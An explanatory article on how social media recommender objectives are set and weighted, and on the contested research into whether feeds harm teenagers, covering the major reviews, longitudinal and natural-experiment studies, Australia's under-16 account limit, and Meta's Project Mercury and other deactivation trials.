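# Setting recommender objectives for teenagers when the evidence of harm is disputed

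## How a feed's objective is set and what the dispute is about

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts, photos and videos a person sees when they open an app such as Instagram, TikTok or X. There are far more posts than anyone could look at, so software called a recommender system selects some and ranks them by score, with the highest at the top. The formula that produces the score is the recommender's objective function, and the company's staff choose what goes into it. On most large platforms, the score is based mainly on predictions of what the user will do, such as whether they will watch, like or comment on a post, or return to the app. This method is usually called engagement-based ranking.

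Researchers disagree about whether such feeds harm teenagers and, if so, which teenagers and how much. *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (National Academies, 2024) accepted a link between social media and harm in some adolescents, but found too little evidence in the literature to conclude that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Companies and governments have acted anyway. *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* (Bell, 4 December 2026) reported that Instagram's owner, Meta, had begun letting American teenagers switch off the app's recommendation algorithm under a settlement with state attorneys general.

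A company has no neutral setting to use while it waits for better evidence. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) that even a feed that shows the newest posts first follows an algorithm. That algorithm favours some posters over others.

### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, also writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compared the feeds of five platforms and found that each platform selects candidates, ranks them, and then assembles the feed.

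Selection cuts a very large pool of posts down to a manageable list. On Instagram, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a lightweight model picks roughly 700 posts, and the system then scores about 500. According to the description X (2026) published with its ranking code, candidates come both from accounts the user follows and from a search across the whole platform. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

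Ranking comes next. A machine-learning model estimates how likely this user is to take each of several actions on each post, mostly by looking at how similar users treated similar posts. X's model produces fifteen such probabilities per post, including the chance of a reply, a share, a block and a report. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. A simplified version with three terms looks like this:

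score = w1 × P(like) + w2 × P(comment) + w3 × expected watch time

P(like) is the predicted probability, between 0 and 1, that the user will like the post. The company uses the weights w1, w2 and w3 to set how much each action counts. A TikTok document leaked to the *New York Times* in 2021 contained a formula with almost the same form, plus a term for whether the user plays the video at all. Gizmodo reprinted the formula.

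In the assembly stage the system adjusts the order so that one author or topic does not fill the screen, and inserts advertisements.

The model learns the probabilities from data, but at Facebook, for example, staff set the weights by hand. In the formula Facebook adopted in 2018, a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. According to Narayanan, the company later found that viral posts were more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 in 2020. According to the reading of Twitter's files in CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, a reply on Twitter in 2023 counted as much as 27 retweets, and a like counted as half a retweet.

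There is no agreed practical way to find the weights that keep the most users coming back, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a summary of a workshop of academics and staff from seven platforms. Experiments can test only a few of the possible combinations, and in records of ordinary use the effect of the weights is mixed up with differences between users.

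The same paper separates four things people may mean when they say a platform "maximises" something. They may mean a company-wide goal, such as daily users, or a team's target over six to twelve months, which the company measures against a holdout group (users randomly kept on the old version of the product). They may also mean the test a new feature must pass in its first week or two, or a term in the ranking formula. The distinction matters to anyone trying to regulate a feed because, if a company lowers the weight on watch time but still judges its teams by time spent, the teams have an incentive to recover that time elsewhere.

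### One weight, three posts

Suppose a fifteen-year-old opens the app and three candidate posts remain. The first is a friend's holiday photo, which she will probably like and scroll past. The second asks followers to take sides in a quarrel. The third is a video of diet tips, which she is less likely to like but will probably watch for a while. Let w1 = 1 and w2 = 2, and let w3, the value of each second of watching, be either 0.001 or 0.01. All the numbers are invented.

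| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | Expected watch time | Score if w3 = 0.001 | Score if w3 = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 0.30 | 0.02 | 5 seconds | 0.345 | 0.39 |
| Quarrel | 0.05 | 0.08 | 20 seconds | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Diet video | 0.10 | 0.01 | 40 seconds | 0.16 | 0.52 |

With the lower weight, the photo comes first and the diet video last. The higher weight reverses the order. The posts and the predictions about the girl are the same in both cases, so the order changes only because the company has changed how much it values a second of her attention.

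We also can't tell from either order what she would want on reflection. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, note that people reply to posts because they are angry and watch videos out of temptation, so engagement is some evidence of value but not the same thing. Platforms try to correct for this with surveys. According to Meta's *Ranking and content*, Meta asks users whether a post was "worth your time" and includes predictions of their answers in the score. These predictions are rough. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers, where 1 would be a perfect match.

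### Where a protection can enter

The most direct way to protect the girl in the example is to change a weight. Moving w3 back to 0.001 sends the diet video to the bottom. But the weight applies to every video, so a long chemistry lesson drops too.

A penalty is more selective. *Recommended Selves* (2026) distinguishes the core of a ranking formula, which consists of engagement predictions, from the full formula, which also includes estimates of whether a post belongs to a category such as clickbait or low-quality news. A company can subtract points based on these estimates. If a classifier gives the diet video a 0.5 probability of promoting extreme dieting and the penalty weight is 0.3, the video loses 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 points. Its score drops from 0.52 to 0.37, below both other posts, even with the higher value on watch time. Meta does something similar. It states in *Explaining ranking*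 that it removes or lowers content that its systems predict to be objectionable. But if a classifier mistakes a video about recovering from an eating disorder for one that encourages the disorder, the helpful video loses the same points.

Neither method deals well with repeated exposure to posts on one sensitive theme, each perhaps harmless alone. X's model scores each post separately, so a post's predicted engagement does not depend on the other posts in the batch. Ten diet videos can therefore all score highly and appear together. To prevent this, a company needs to limit what appears in the sequence regardless of scores, for example by allowing no more than two dieting videos in any twenty posts. The mechanism for such rules already exists, since X lowers the scores of further posts by an author who has already appeared. A rule about themes would also need a classifier, but it would only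 have to recognise the theme, not judge whether each video was harmful.

The remaining option is to place a protection outside ranking. A daily time cap leaves the order of posts unchanged but limits how far down the list a teenager can go. A minimum age keeps younger users off the platform. Australia, for example, requires certain platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Recommender Systems* (2026). A non-personalised feed, which does not rely on predictions from the user's own behaviour, replaces the ranking formula instead of adjusting it.

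The effect of any such option depends heavily on its default. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document from 2021 on a setting that hid the number of likes on posts. The document reports that 0.72% of users turned the setting on when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when it was on by default. An opt-out from Instagram's algorithm may therefore reach few of the teenagers it is meant for, because those who do nothing keep the personalised feed.

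### Three causal questions

The causal effect of a product is the difference between what happens to people who have it and what would have happened to the same people without it. That difference depends on what "without it" means, and arguments about teenagers and social media often shift between three meanings.

One version of the question compares having social media with not having it at all, and this is the version that matters for a minimum age. The effect comes from private messages, group chats, bullying and contact with friends as well as the feed, and it depends on what the teenager would otherwise be doing. Researchers study it with deactivation trials, in which randomly chosen users stop using a platform for a time.

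Another question, relevant to time caps, is how the effects of more time compare with those of less. A teenager who cuts down from three hours a day to one still has her accounts and her friends' messages, and may lose only the late-night scrolling. Cutting two of her three hours need not have two thirds of the effect of quitting, because the third hour may do more harm than the first, or the first may do most of the good.

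The last compares one ranking rule with another among people who all keep using the app. This is the comparison that bears directly on weights, penalties and constraints. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) made it on X by switching the algorithmic feed on for some users and off for others. The effect of ranking can be hard to isolate because changing the ranking usually changes time spent as well. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent less time on the apps. If such users felt better, the cause might be that they saw different posts or that they saw fewer.

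Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If a perfect trial found that quitting Instagram made no difference to teenagers' well-being on average, the feed could still be doing harm that was offset by the benefit of staying in touch with friends. A better formula would then keep the benefit and remove some of the harm. If the trial found that quitting helped a great deal, but the damage came from cruel private messages, changing the ranking weights would not reduce it.

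### Correlation, randomisation and the size of effects

Most research on the subject is correlational and measures whether teenagers who use social media more also report worse health. The National Academies committee explains that such a link is hard to interpret because social media may make teenagers unhappy, unhappy teenagers may turn to social media, or something else, such as trouble at home, may lead to both.

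Randomisation deals with this problem. If a coin toss decides who gets the new feed, the two groups will be alike on average in family life, temperament and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Any later difference larger than chance would produce must then come from the feed. Platforms constantly run such experiments, called A/B tests. One limitation, which Narayanan describes, is that the method assumes each user's behaviour is independent of everyone else's. If one girl in a class gets a gentler feed while her classmates keep the old one, the experiment cannot show what would happen if all of them changed. Effects that pass between people in this way are called peer effects.

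Researchers usually report effects on well-being in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. If a questionnaire has an average of 50 and an SD of 10, an effect of 0.05 SD is half a point. A drop of that size would move a teenager from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. By the usual statistical conventions, a trial needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD. A smaller trial that finds no significant effect may have been too small to detect one, so its confidence interval, the range of effects compatible with the data, is more informative than the lack of significance.

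A 0.05 SD drop in well-being would hardly matter for one teenager, but it might matter across a population. If well-being follows a bell curve and 10% of teenagers fall below the level at which a doctor would be concerned, lowering everyone's well-being by 0.05 SD raises that share to about 10.9%, or nine more teenagers in every thousand.

The average may also hide a much larger effect on a few teenagers. If 5% of teenagers lose 0.6 SD and the rest lose nothing, the average loss is 0.03 SD. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for most viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder. This possibility is a good reason to look for vulnerable groups, but it isn't evidence that they exist. At the workshop, participants from several platforms said they often saw large differences between countries, ages, and heavy and light users, while others had found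 that most changes affected most groups in similar proportion. Researchers have to name the vulnerable group before the trial and recruit enough of its members. If they search through dozens of groups afterwards, a few will show an effect by chance.

### Two ways of deciding

A company or regulator that must settle on a formula now can respond to this uncertainty in two broad ways.

A precautionary approach means acting on plausible serious harm before anyone has established causation. KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025) takes this approach to defaults, saying that a platform must give minors a non-personalised feed when it has too little information about what is of long-term value to them.

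An evidence-threshold approach leaves the feed as it is until evidence of causation meets a standard set in advance. The standard might be two randomised trials that each find a loss of well-being greater than 0.1 SD.

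## Two readings of the evidence on social media and teenagers

An evidence threshold is useful only if people can agree whether the evidence has met it, but two prominent reviews of social media and adolescents reach opposite conclusions. The National Academies committee judged broad restrictions on young people's online access to be "neither practical nor desirable". *Social Media Is Harming Young People* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026), a chapter for the World Happiness Report, concluded that the major platforms are dangerous to children and endorsed Australia's decision to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Jonathan Haidt and Zachary Rausch, both at New York University, had already argued for policy changes in the book *The Anxious Generation*, and they say in the chapter that they are "making the case for the prosecution".

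### The committee's case against broad limits

The committee started from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. These generally found small effects and weak associations. Most of the pooled studies were cross-sectional, meaning researchers measured social media use and health at the same time. The committee thought good and bad experiences might cancel out in the averages. Teenagers who are ill, bereaved or excluded may find support online that they can't find nearby. Among lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender teenagers, social media use is associated with fewer depressive symptoms but also a higher risk of bullying.

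It then reviewed the ways social media might do harm, such as unflattering comparisons with other people and lost sleep, and found them hard to separate from other influences. For instance, young people in the richest families tend to limit their social media use, so a teenager who scrolls late into the night may also differ from her classmates in family income.

The committee wrote that it would accept restrictions to protect the most vulnerable if the overall experience were neutral or harmful. It rejected them because it thought the benefits were real. Its objection to broad limits therefore depends at least as much on those benefits as on doubts about harm, and evidence that teenagers could find the same support elsewhere would weaken the objection considerably.

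The committee did want platforms to change their design. It asked the International Organization for Standardization to bring companies, academics and civil society together to write standards for design, transparency and data use. It also asked platforms to put those standards into their terms of service, as a step towards making them enforceable.

### The case that the product is unsafe

Haidt and Rausch separate two questions. The first is whether ordinary use of social media substantially raises a young person's risk of mental health problems or regularly exposes them to serious direct harm such as sexual blackmail. The second is whether the spread of social media in the early 2010s was a major cause of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety in many Western countries. They regard the first as easier to answer, because researchers can survey current users and run experiments with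 them. They argue that when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited the National Academies in the US Senate in 2024, he was quoting a finding about historical trends, which does not show whether the product is safe.

They then set out seven lines of evidence. Three are testimony from young people, from the adults around them and from inside the companies. The other four are cross-sectional studies, longitudinal studies (which follow the same people over time), trials in which people cut down on social media, and natural experiments.

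Much of the testimony comes from surveys. In one by the Pew Research Center, 25% of American teenage girls and 14% of boys said social media harmed their mental health. When Haidt and Rausch polled Americans aged 18 to 27, 47% wished TikTok had never been invented and 34% wished the same of Instagram, compared with 15% for YouTube. Haidt and Rausch think people can recognize harm from social media as they would a food allergy, because some effects appear within minutes and recur often enough to notice a pattern, whereas people are often wrong about the causes of slow diseases such as cancer. The allergy comparison is plausible for a bad night's sleep or a cruel comment, but less so for depression that builds up over years, which is the outcome researchers argue about most. In the Pew survey, 74% of teenagers also said social media made them feel more connected to their friends' lives. Haidt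 and Rausch reply that teenagers would report benefits from alcohol too, and that this would not settle whether it was safe for them.

The company documents vary in value as evidence. A survey of more than 200,000 Instagram users found that 13% of those aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week, which is good evidence of what teenagers experienced on the app. A TikTok executive's remark that children watch because the algorithm "is really good" is evidence only of what one executive believed. Many of the quotations come from the court filings of states that were suing the companies, whose lawyers naturally chose the most damaging ones.

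Haidt and Rausch then ask the reader to act as a juror in a civil trial and decide whether the platforms are more likely than not to be unsafe. They conclude that the platforms are, and use multiplication to estimate how many people are affected. They estimate that 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 use at least one platform. If 10% have a problem controlling their use, that is nearly four million people. They also apply Instagram's 13% to the same 39 million and get 5.7 million adolescents who receive unwanted sexual advances in any given week. The correct product is 5.1 million, and even that is a guess, because the 13% described only Instagram users aged 13 to 15. For depression, they take an average effect of 0.22 SD from trials of reducing social media use and calculate that a shift of that size would reduce clinical depression by about a third.

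Haidt and Rausch conclude that harm to millions is a change at the population level. The committee used the same phrase to mean an overall change in adolescents' health. Suppose that social media lowers the well-being of 10% of those 39 million teenagers by 0.5 SD and raises the well-being of another 50% by 0.1 SD. The average would not change, because the losses and gains cancel, but 3.9 million teenagers would be worse off. In that case, the committee's report of no overall change and Haidt and Rausch's report of harm to millions could both be true.

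### How a weak correlation can mean a doubled risk

Researchers also disagree about how strong the association is. Haidt and Rausch rely on a study of 10,904 fourteen-year-olds in the UK, published by Kelly and colleagues in 2019. Those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one hour. Among girls, the heavier users were 2.65 times as likely.

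The psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three large datasets in the same year and thought the association too small to justify a change in policy. Jeff Hancock and colleagues pooled 226 studies in 2022 and found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The National Academies cited their meta-analysis prominently.

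Haidt and Rausch object that both analyses combined unlike things. The well-being measure in Orben and Przybylski's work included whether a child shares toys and does what adults ask. Haidt, Jean Twenge and two colleagues reanalysed the data using only symptoms of anxiety and depression, and only social media instead of all digital media. They found that one SD more social media use was associated with well-being about 0.20 SD lower for girls and 0.04 SD lower for boys. Hancock's results also look different when the outcomes are separated, with correlations of 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety.

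A correlation of this size and a doubled risk can describe the same teenagers. Suppose the correlation between time on social media and depressive symptoms is 0.20, and heavy users spend 2.5 SD more time on it than light users. Heavy users will then score about 0.5 SD higher on depressive symptoms (2.5 × 0.20). If symptoms follow a bell curve and 10% of light users are above the cut-off for depression, about 22% of heavy users will be above it. It is then correct both that heavy users have about twice the risk of light users and that time on social media accounts for 4% of the variation in symptoms across all users (0.20 squared), which makes it a poor predictor of any one teenager's symptoms.

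The narrower analysis is a fair test of the claim that heavy use makes girls anxious and depressed, but it isn't an estimate for teenagers in general. Part of the difference may be due to chance, because the researchers singled out girls after the first results were published.

Separating the outcomes does not show what causes what, either. Adolescents in the English city of Bradford spent nearly three and a half hours a day on social media, according to *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, which measured use and health at the same time. The study estimated that a three-hour daily limit could remove as many as 13 cases of clinical-level anxiety and depression per school, assuming the relationship is causal. If unhappiness leads teenagers to use social media more, the limit might not remove any cases.

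### Following the same teenagers for years

Longitudinal studies can at least show whether social media use or mental health problems came first. Candice Odgers, a psychologist and the most vocal critic of Haidt and Rausch, argued in *Nature* that when such studies find a link, it suggests that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited do not support this. They say one of the studies measured activities such as emailing and messaging, not time on social media.

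In support, they cite Riehm and colleagues, who followed 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 and found that heavy social media use predicted later symptoms of anxiety and depression. They also cite Grund and Luciana, who found that earlier symptoms did not predict later use. But they acknowledge other studies in which use and symptoms each predicted the other, so both explanations may be partly right.

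*The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026), one of the more careful studies, used yearly surveys of 1,195 young people in Melbourne, recruited at about age nine. It compared social media use in one year with mental health in the next, adjusting for earlier depression and anxiety, bullying, parental support, sleep and exercise. Using social media for more than two hours on a school day, rather than less than one, was associated with 6.3 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 adolescents a year later (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 9.9). The difference was largest among girls aged 12 and 13, at 10.8 per 100, though with a wider interval (2.7 to 18.9). Overall results for anxiety were inconclusive, and there was no clear pattern for self-harm.

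In relative terms, the heavier users in Melbourne had a 29% higher risk of high depressive symptoms. That is much less than the doubling in the UK study, although Kelly and colleagues compared more extreme groups and lacked the same yearly measurements. The Melbourne researchers could adjust only for what they measured, so other causes could still account for part of the link. Data for at least one variable were missing for 79% of participants, and the researchers filled the gaps statistically.

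The results on age matter for feed design because a company can set different weights for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Orben, Przybylski and two colleagues reported in 2022 that social media use was most closely linked to poor well-being at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. Haidt and Rausch cite this in support of a minimum age of 16, although Orben and Przybylski had earlier thought the overall association too small to act on. In the Melbourne data, the risk was greatest at ages 12 and 13 for both sexes, which is consistent with the 2022 finding for girls but not for boys.

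### When Facebook and broadband arrived

A natural experiment uses an event that gives some people social media before others, for reasons unrelated to their mental health. Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006, and Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin used this as a natural experiment to compare colleges that had Facebook with colleges that did not have it yet.

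The first colleges to get Facebook may have been unusual to begin with, so the researchers compared changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, the share of students with symptoms of depression rises from 20% to 24% at a college that gets Facebook, and from 22% to 23% at one that doesn't. The estimated effect is the first rise minus the second, or three percentage points. This estimate is right only if the two colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. According to Haidt and Rausch, the study found that symptoms of mental illness increased soon after Facebook reached a campus.

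Unlike a trial of scattered individuals, this design captures peer effects, because whole campuses got access together. But Haidt and Rausch themselves point out that Facebook was then a text-based site that college students used on desktop computers. Any harm it did them came without short videos or smartphones, and the size of the effect may be quite different for a 13-year-old on TikTok.

Other researchers have studied the spread of high-speed internet, assuming that it greatly increased time on social media. Haidt and Rausch cite studies in Germany, Italy, Spain, England and the United States that found worse mental health after broadband arrived, with larger effects among young people, especially girls. In Spain, for example, diagnoses of mental disorders among adolescents rose.

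Haidt and Rausch found one study that pointed the other way. Johnson and Persico examined the expansion of broadband in the United States from 2000 to 2008 and reported better well-being and fewer suicides, which they attributed mainly to stronger local economies. Haidt and Rausch treat this as an exception, but it also exposes a weakness in the other studies. Broadband brings jobs, games, shopping and pornography as well as social media, and any of these could improve or harm mental health. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that studies of this kind work only if the event affects the outcome solely through the thing being studied, an assumption that is difficult to justify for social media.

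### What a randomised trial can settle

Project Mercury and other trials of quitting social media avoid the problem of unmeasured causes, so many researchers give them the most weight. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who include Orben and Arvind Narayanan, think this is a mistake when the question is about society as a whole. In their view, a trial of individuals is neither necessary nor sufficient for a causal conclusion.

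Part of their reasoning concerns how much peer effects might matter. Haidt and Rausch describe a study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues in which American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked what they would want if most others on campus gave up the apps too, the average fell below zero, meaning that students would have paid for this to happen. A trial that assigns individuals measures the effect of leaving alone, but a minimum age is meant to make everyone leave together. To measure the effect of leaving together, researchers would have to assign whole networks of friends and family to the same group, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no trial that had done so.

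They also argue that stopping something for a few weeks doesn't necessarily undo years of its effects. If someone gives up a language app for a week and still speaks the language, that doesn't mean the app taught her nothing. The early effects of stopping can even be the opposite of the long-term ones. Smokers who quit for two weeks tend to become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial could make smoking look good for them.

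These arguments weaken null results more than positive ones. If teenagers feel no better after two weeks without social media, long-term harm is still possible. If they do feel better, something about their recent use was probably making them feel worse, though a nationwide limit might have a larger or smaller effect. But a theory of harm that survives every null trial becomes hard to test. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose testing it by triangulation, which combines trials, observational studies and models of how effects spread between people. Each method rests on different assumptions, so a result that appears in all of them is unlikely to come from a flaw in any one. They point out that climate scientists and conservation biologists have made progress this way without randomised trials of whole systems.

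The seven lines of evidence that Haidt and Rausch call independent share some sources of error. Teenagers, parents and teachers hear the same news stories about phones, which could influence what they all report. Most of the cross-sectional and longitudinal studies rely on teenagers' own estimates of their hours and symptoms, and an unmeasured problem at home could distort both kinds of study. Agreement between the seven lines is still evidence of harm, but it is weaker than it would be if their possible errors were unrelated.

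Bak-Coleman and colleagues also argue that the net effect of social media is often the wrong thing to measure. They say governments can't remove social media from whole populations, so they would learn more from studies of particular design choices, for example whether engagement-based ranking leads to unhealthy overuse. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that removal is conceivable for a specific group such as children, and mention that Australia has decided to try it.

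### Australia's under-16 limit

The Australian limit took effect on 10 December 2025. It applies to accounts, so children may still watch whatever a platform shows without a login. *Early days, early insights* (2026), by the regulator eSafety, surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the limit began and again about three months later.

| Measure | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
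| Has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Says most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent unaware of child's recent social media use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The most common reason children gave for still having an account, cited by about half of them, was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being, and 65.4% believed the limit had not affected them.

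We can learn almost nothing from that result about whether social media is harmful, because so few children stopped using it. If giving it up raised a child's well-being by 0.2 SD, the 4.4 percentage point fall in the share of users would raise the average by about 0.009 SD (0.2 × 0.044), far too little for a survey of 803 children to detect. The survey also had no comparison group. Its first round took place at the end of the Australian school year and its second a few months into the next, and either date could affect how children felt. eSafety concluded that nobody could yet judge whether the policy would achieve its aims.

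*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) had a comparison group because it used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just below a legal threshold with people just above it. An adolescent one month short of 16 is much like one who turned 16 a month ago, except that the law covers only the younger one. If the law reduces social media use, use should jump suddenly at the sixteenth birthday.

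The researchers recruited 436 adolescents and followed up 408, but only 87 were close enough to the threshold to be included in the main estimate. The share who used social media every day differed by about five percentage points between the two sides of the threshold. The confidence interval ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, so the study is compatible with almost any effect. The researchers had designed it to detect a very large effect, a halving of daily use. The before-and-after figures are a little more suggestive. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. A law that platforms had partly enforced could produce that pattern, but so could chance, since the older group had only about 100 people.

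Friends' behavior would still bias a larger version of the study. Someone who has just turned 16 has many friends who are 15, and if they leave Instagram, he may use it less himself. The jump at 16 would then understate the effect of the law. The study also would not measure the effect on 12-year-olds, the group for whom the Melbourne study found the greatest risk.

Weak compliance was foreseeable. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 365 young Australians in the six weeks before the limit began. Only a quarter of the social media users among them intended to stop. The same team is now following adolescents' mental health through four rounds of surveys (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026, *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes*). eSafety has scheduled surveys until the end of 2027 and will add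 smartphone tracking and administrative records. With larger samples, it also plans to compare children who kept their accounts with children who lost them. That comparison will need care, because children who work to keep an account may differ in many ways from those who let it go.

Other countries are acting before these results are available. According to Barnes and colleagues, the UK government announced plans for a similar limit in June 2026, and France's National Assembly has passed a bill that covers children under 15.

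### Facts, questions and the burden of proof

Some of the disagreement between the two reviews is factual, and better studies could reduce it. Researchers still don't know how much of the link between heavy use and depression is causal, whether the effect is concentrated among girls in early adolescence, or how many teenagers would lose support they couldn't replace. Direct harms are less disputed. Haidt and Rausch say they know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents encounter things like cyberbullying, violent images and sexual predators on the major platforms every year.

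Other differences would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers. Haidt and Rausch consider a product unsafe if it harms a substantial share of its young users, whatever the majority gain from it. The committee asked about the balance of harms and benefits, and about adolescents' health as a whole. A study showing that social media helps seven teenagers in ten and harms one in ten would support both readings.

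They also differ over who should bear the consequences of a mistake. Haidt and Rausch think a mistaken restriction would do little harm, because children would mainly have to wait until they were 16, while mistaken inaction would be catastrophic for millions. Yet they ask readers to apply the civil standard of proof, which they say is appropriate when neither error is much worse than the other. If they are right about how harmful each error would be, that supports acting on a probability well below 50%. If the committee is right about the benefits, a mistaken restriction does substantial harm to teenagers who depend on online support, and the required probability rises. The burden of proof is therefore partly a factual matter too, and it should vary with the measure. Lowering the score of diet videos takes much less away from a lonely teenager than closing her account, so it should require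 less evidence.

Very little of the evidence in either review concerns ranking. Surveys cover "social media" as a whole or hours of use. The Facebook study measured the effects of an entire product's arrival, the broadband studies measured the effects of the internet's arrival, and Australia's limit removes accounts. The National Academies committee described how a feed might do harm, by prioritizing provocative posts and then showing more of whatever the user responds to, but presented this as a possible mechanism, not a measured effect. A company that fully accepted the argument that social media harms teenagers would still not know whether to reduce the weight on watch time, limit repeated exposure to diet videos, or leave the feed alone and stop adult strangers from messaging children.

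## Project Mercury and other trials of quitting social media

In late 2019, researchers at Meta designed a trial, code-named Mercury, to find out how Facebook and Instagram affect their users. They planned to ask randomly chosen users to give up both apps for a month, and to compare them with users who carried on as normal. The survey company Nielsen would help collect answers about well-being, political polarization, news and daily social contact, which Meta could combine with records of app and smartphone use. Meta stopped the project after a pilot in which people gave up Facebook for a week.

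Project Mercury became public in November 2025 through a court brief, *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). Lawyers for six American school districts wrote it to persuade a federal judge in California to let their case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google go to trial.

### What the documents say and what the lawyers allege

The lawyers quote fragments of Meta's documents and add their own interpretation, but they quote the central finding directly. According to slides from September 2020, participants "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness, and social comparison" (judging oneself against other people) after a week without Facebook.

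The objections from Meta's staff are also known from quotations. After someone at the company blamed the result on "the existing media narrative", Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, asked whether the effect could really be "all due to media conditioning/perception". Another employee wrote that the Nielsen study "does show causal impact on social comparison", which is only one of the four outcomes. A third worried that if Meta withheld bad results and they leaked, it would look like a tobacco company that had hidden what it knew about cigarettes.

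The lawyers allege that the results disappointed Meta, that it stopped the project to avoid learning more, and that it lied to Congress. In December 2020, US senators asked whether Facebook could determine if heavier use among teenage girls correlated with signs of depression or anxiety, and the company answered no. The pilot by itself doesn't show that the answer was false, because the lawyers never say whether any of the participants were teenage girls. They also cite a 2019 document in which Meta staff wrote that young people blamed Instagram for their anxiety and depression. That is closer to the senators' question, but it records what young people believed rather than a measured correlation.

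The brief gives no sample size, ages or effect sizes for the pilot, so "lower" could mean a twentieth of a standard deviation or half of one. The documents that would answer this were not public when the lawyers filed, and Meta had asked the court to strike them, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal.

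### Meta's explanation

Meta doesn't deny that the pilot took place or that people reported feeling better. Stone said the company stopped because the method was flawed. In posts quoted in LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025), he explained that the researchers had designed the study to overcome expectation effects, in which people feel better because they expect to. The pilot was meant to test that design, and he said it didn't work and showed only that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better without it.

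That pattern has two possible explanations. Suppose that users who think Facebook is bad for them improve by 0.3 SD during a week away and everyone else stays the same. Their belief may have caused the improvement, or Facebook may really upset them and they hold the belief because they have noticed. Knowing who improved doesn't show which explanation is right, so Stone's description, even if accurate, is more a reason to run a better trial than to dismiss the result.

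At about the same time, Meta took part in another trial of quitting, as part of a study of the 2020 US election. The terms of that study gave outside academics the final word on the analysis and prevented Meta from blocking publication. But the company kept Mercury's results to itself. According to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*, a senior Meta data analyst later defended the general practice of keeping research internal, telling a Tennessee jury that outsiders would misinterpret and misrepresent research on users.

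### Published trials and their numbers

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott et al., 2020) had already reported a longer trial. The researchers recruited 1,661 Facebook users and paid a random group to stay off the site for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who quit scored about 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being than the control group. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarized.

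The 2020 election trial was far larger. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app. The researchers offered $150 to a randomly chosen 27% if they stayed off the app for six weeks, and $25 to the rest, the control group, if they stayed off for just the first week. At the end of the six weeks, both groups reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

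On a typical day, 15 to 20% of the quitting group still used the app, compared with about 90% of the control group. The researchers therefore scaled up the difference in outcomes between the groups to estimate the effect of quitting completely. For Facebook, the difference was about 0.052 SD before scaling. The offer had produced only 87% of the drop in use that full compliance would have, so they divided 0.052 by 0.87 to get 0.060 SD. For Instagram, the estimate was 0.041 SD.

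These effects are small. Averaged across both apps and all three questions, the improvement was as if 3.8% of people had moved from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The Facebook result was very unlikely to be due to chance. The Instagram result is less certain because it missed the researchers' threshold for significance after they corrected for testing 61 outcomes.

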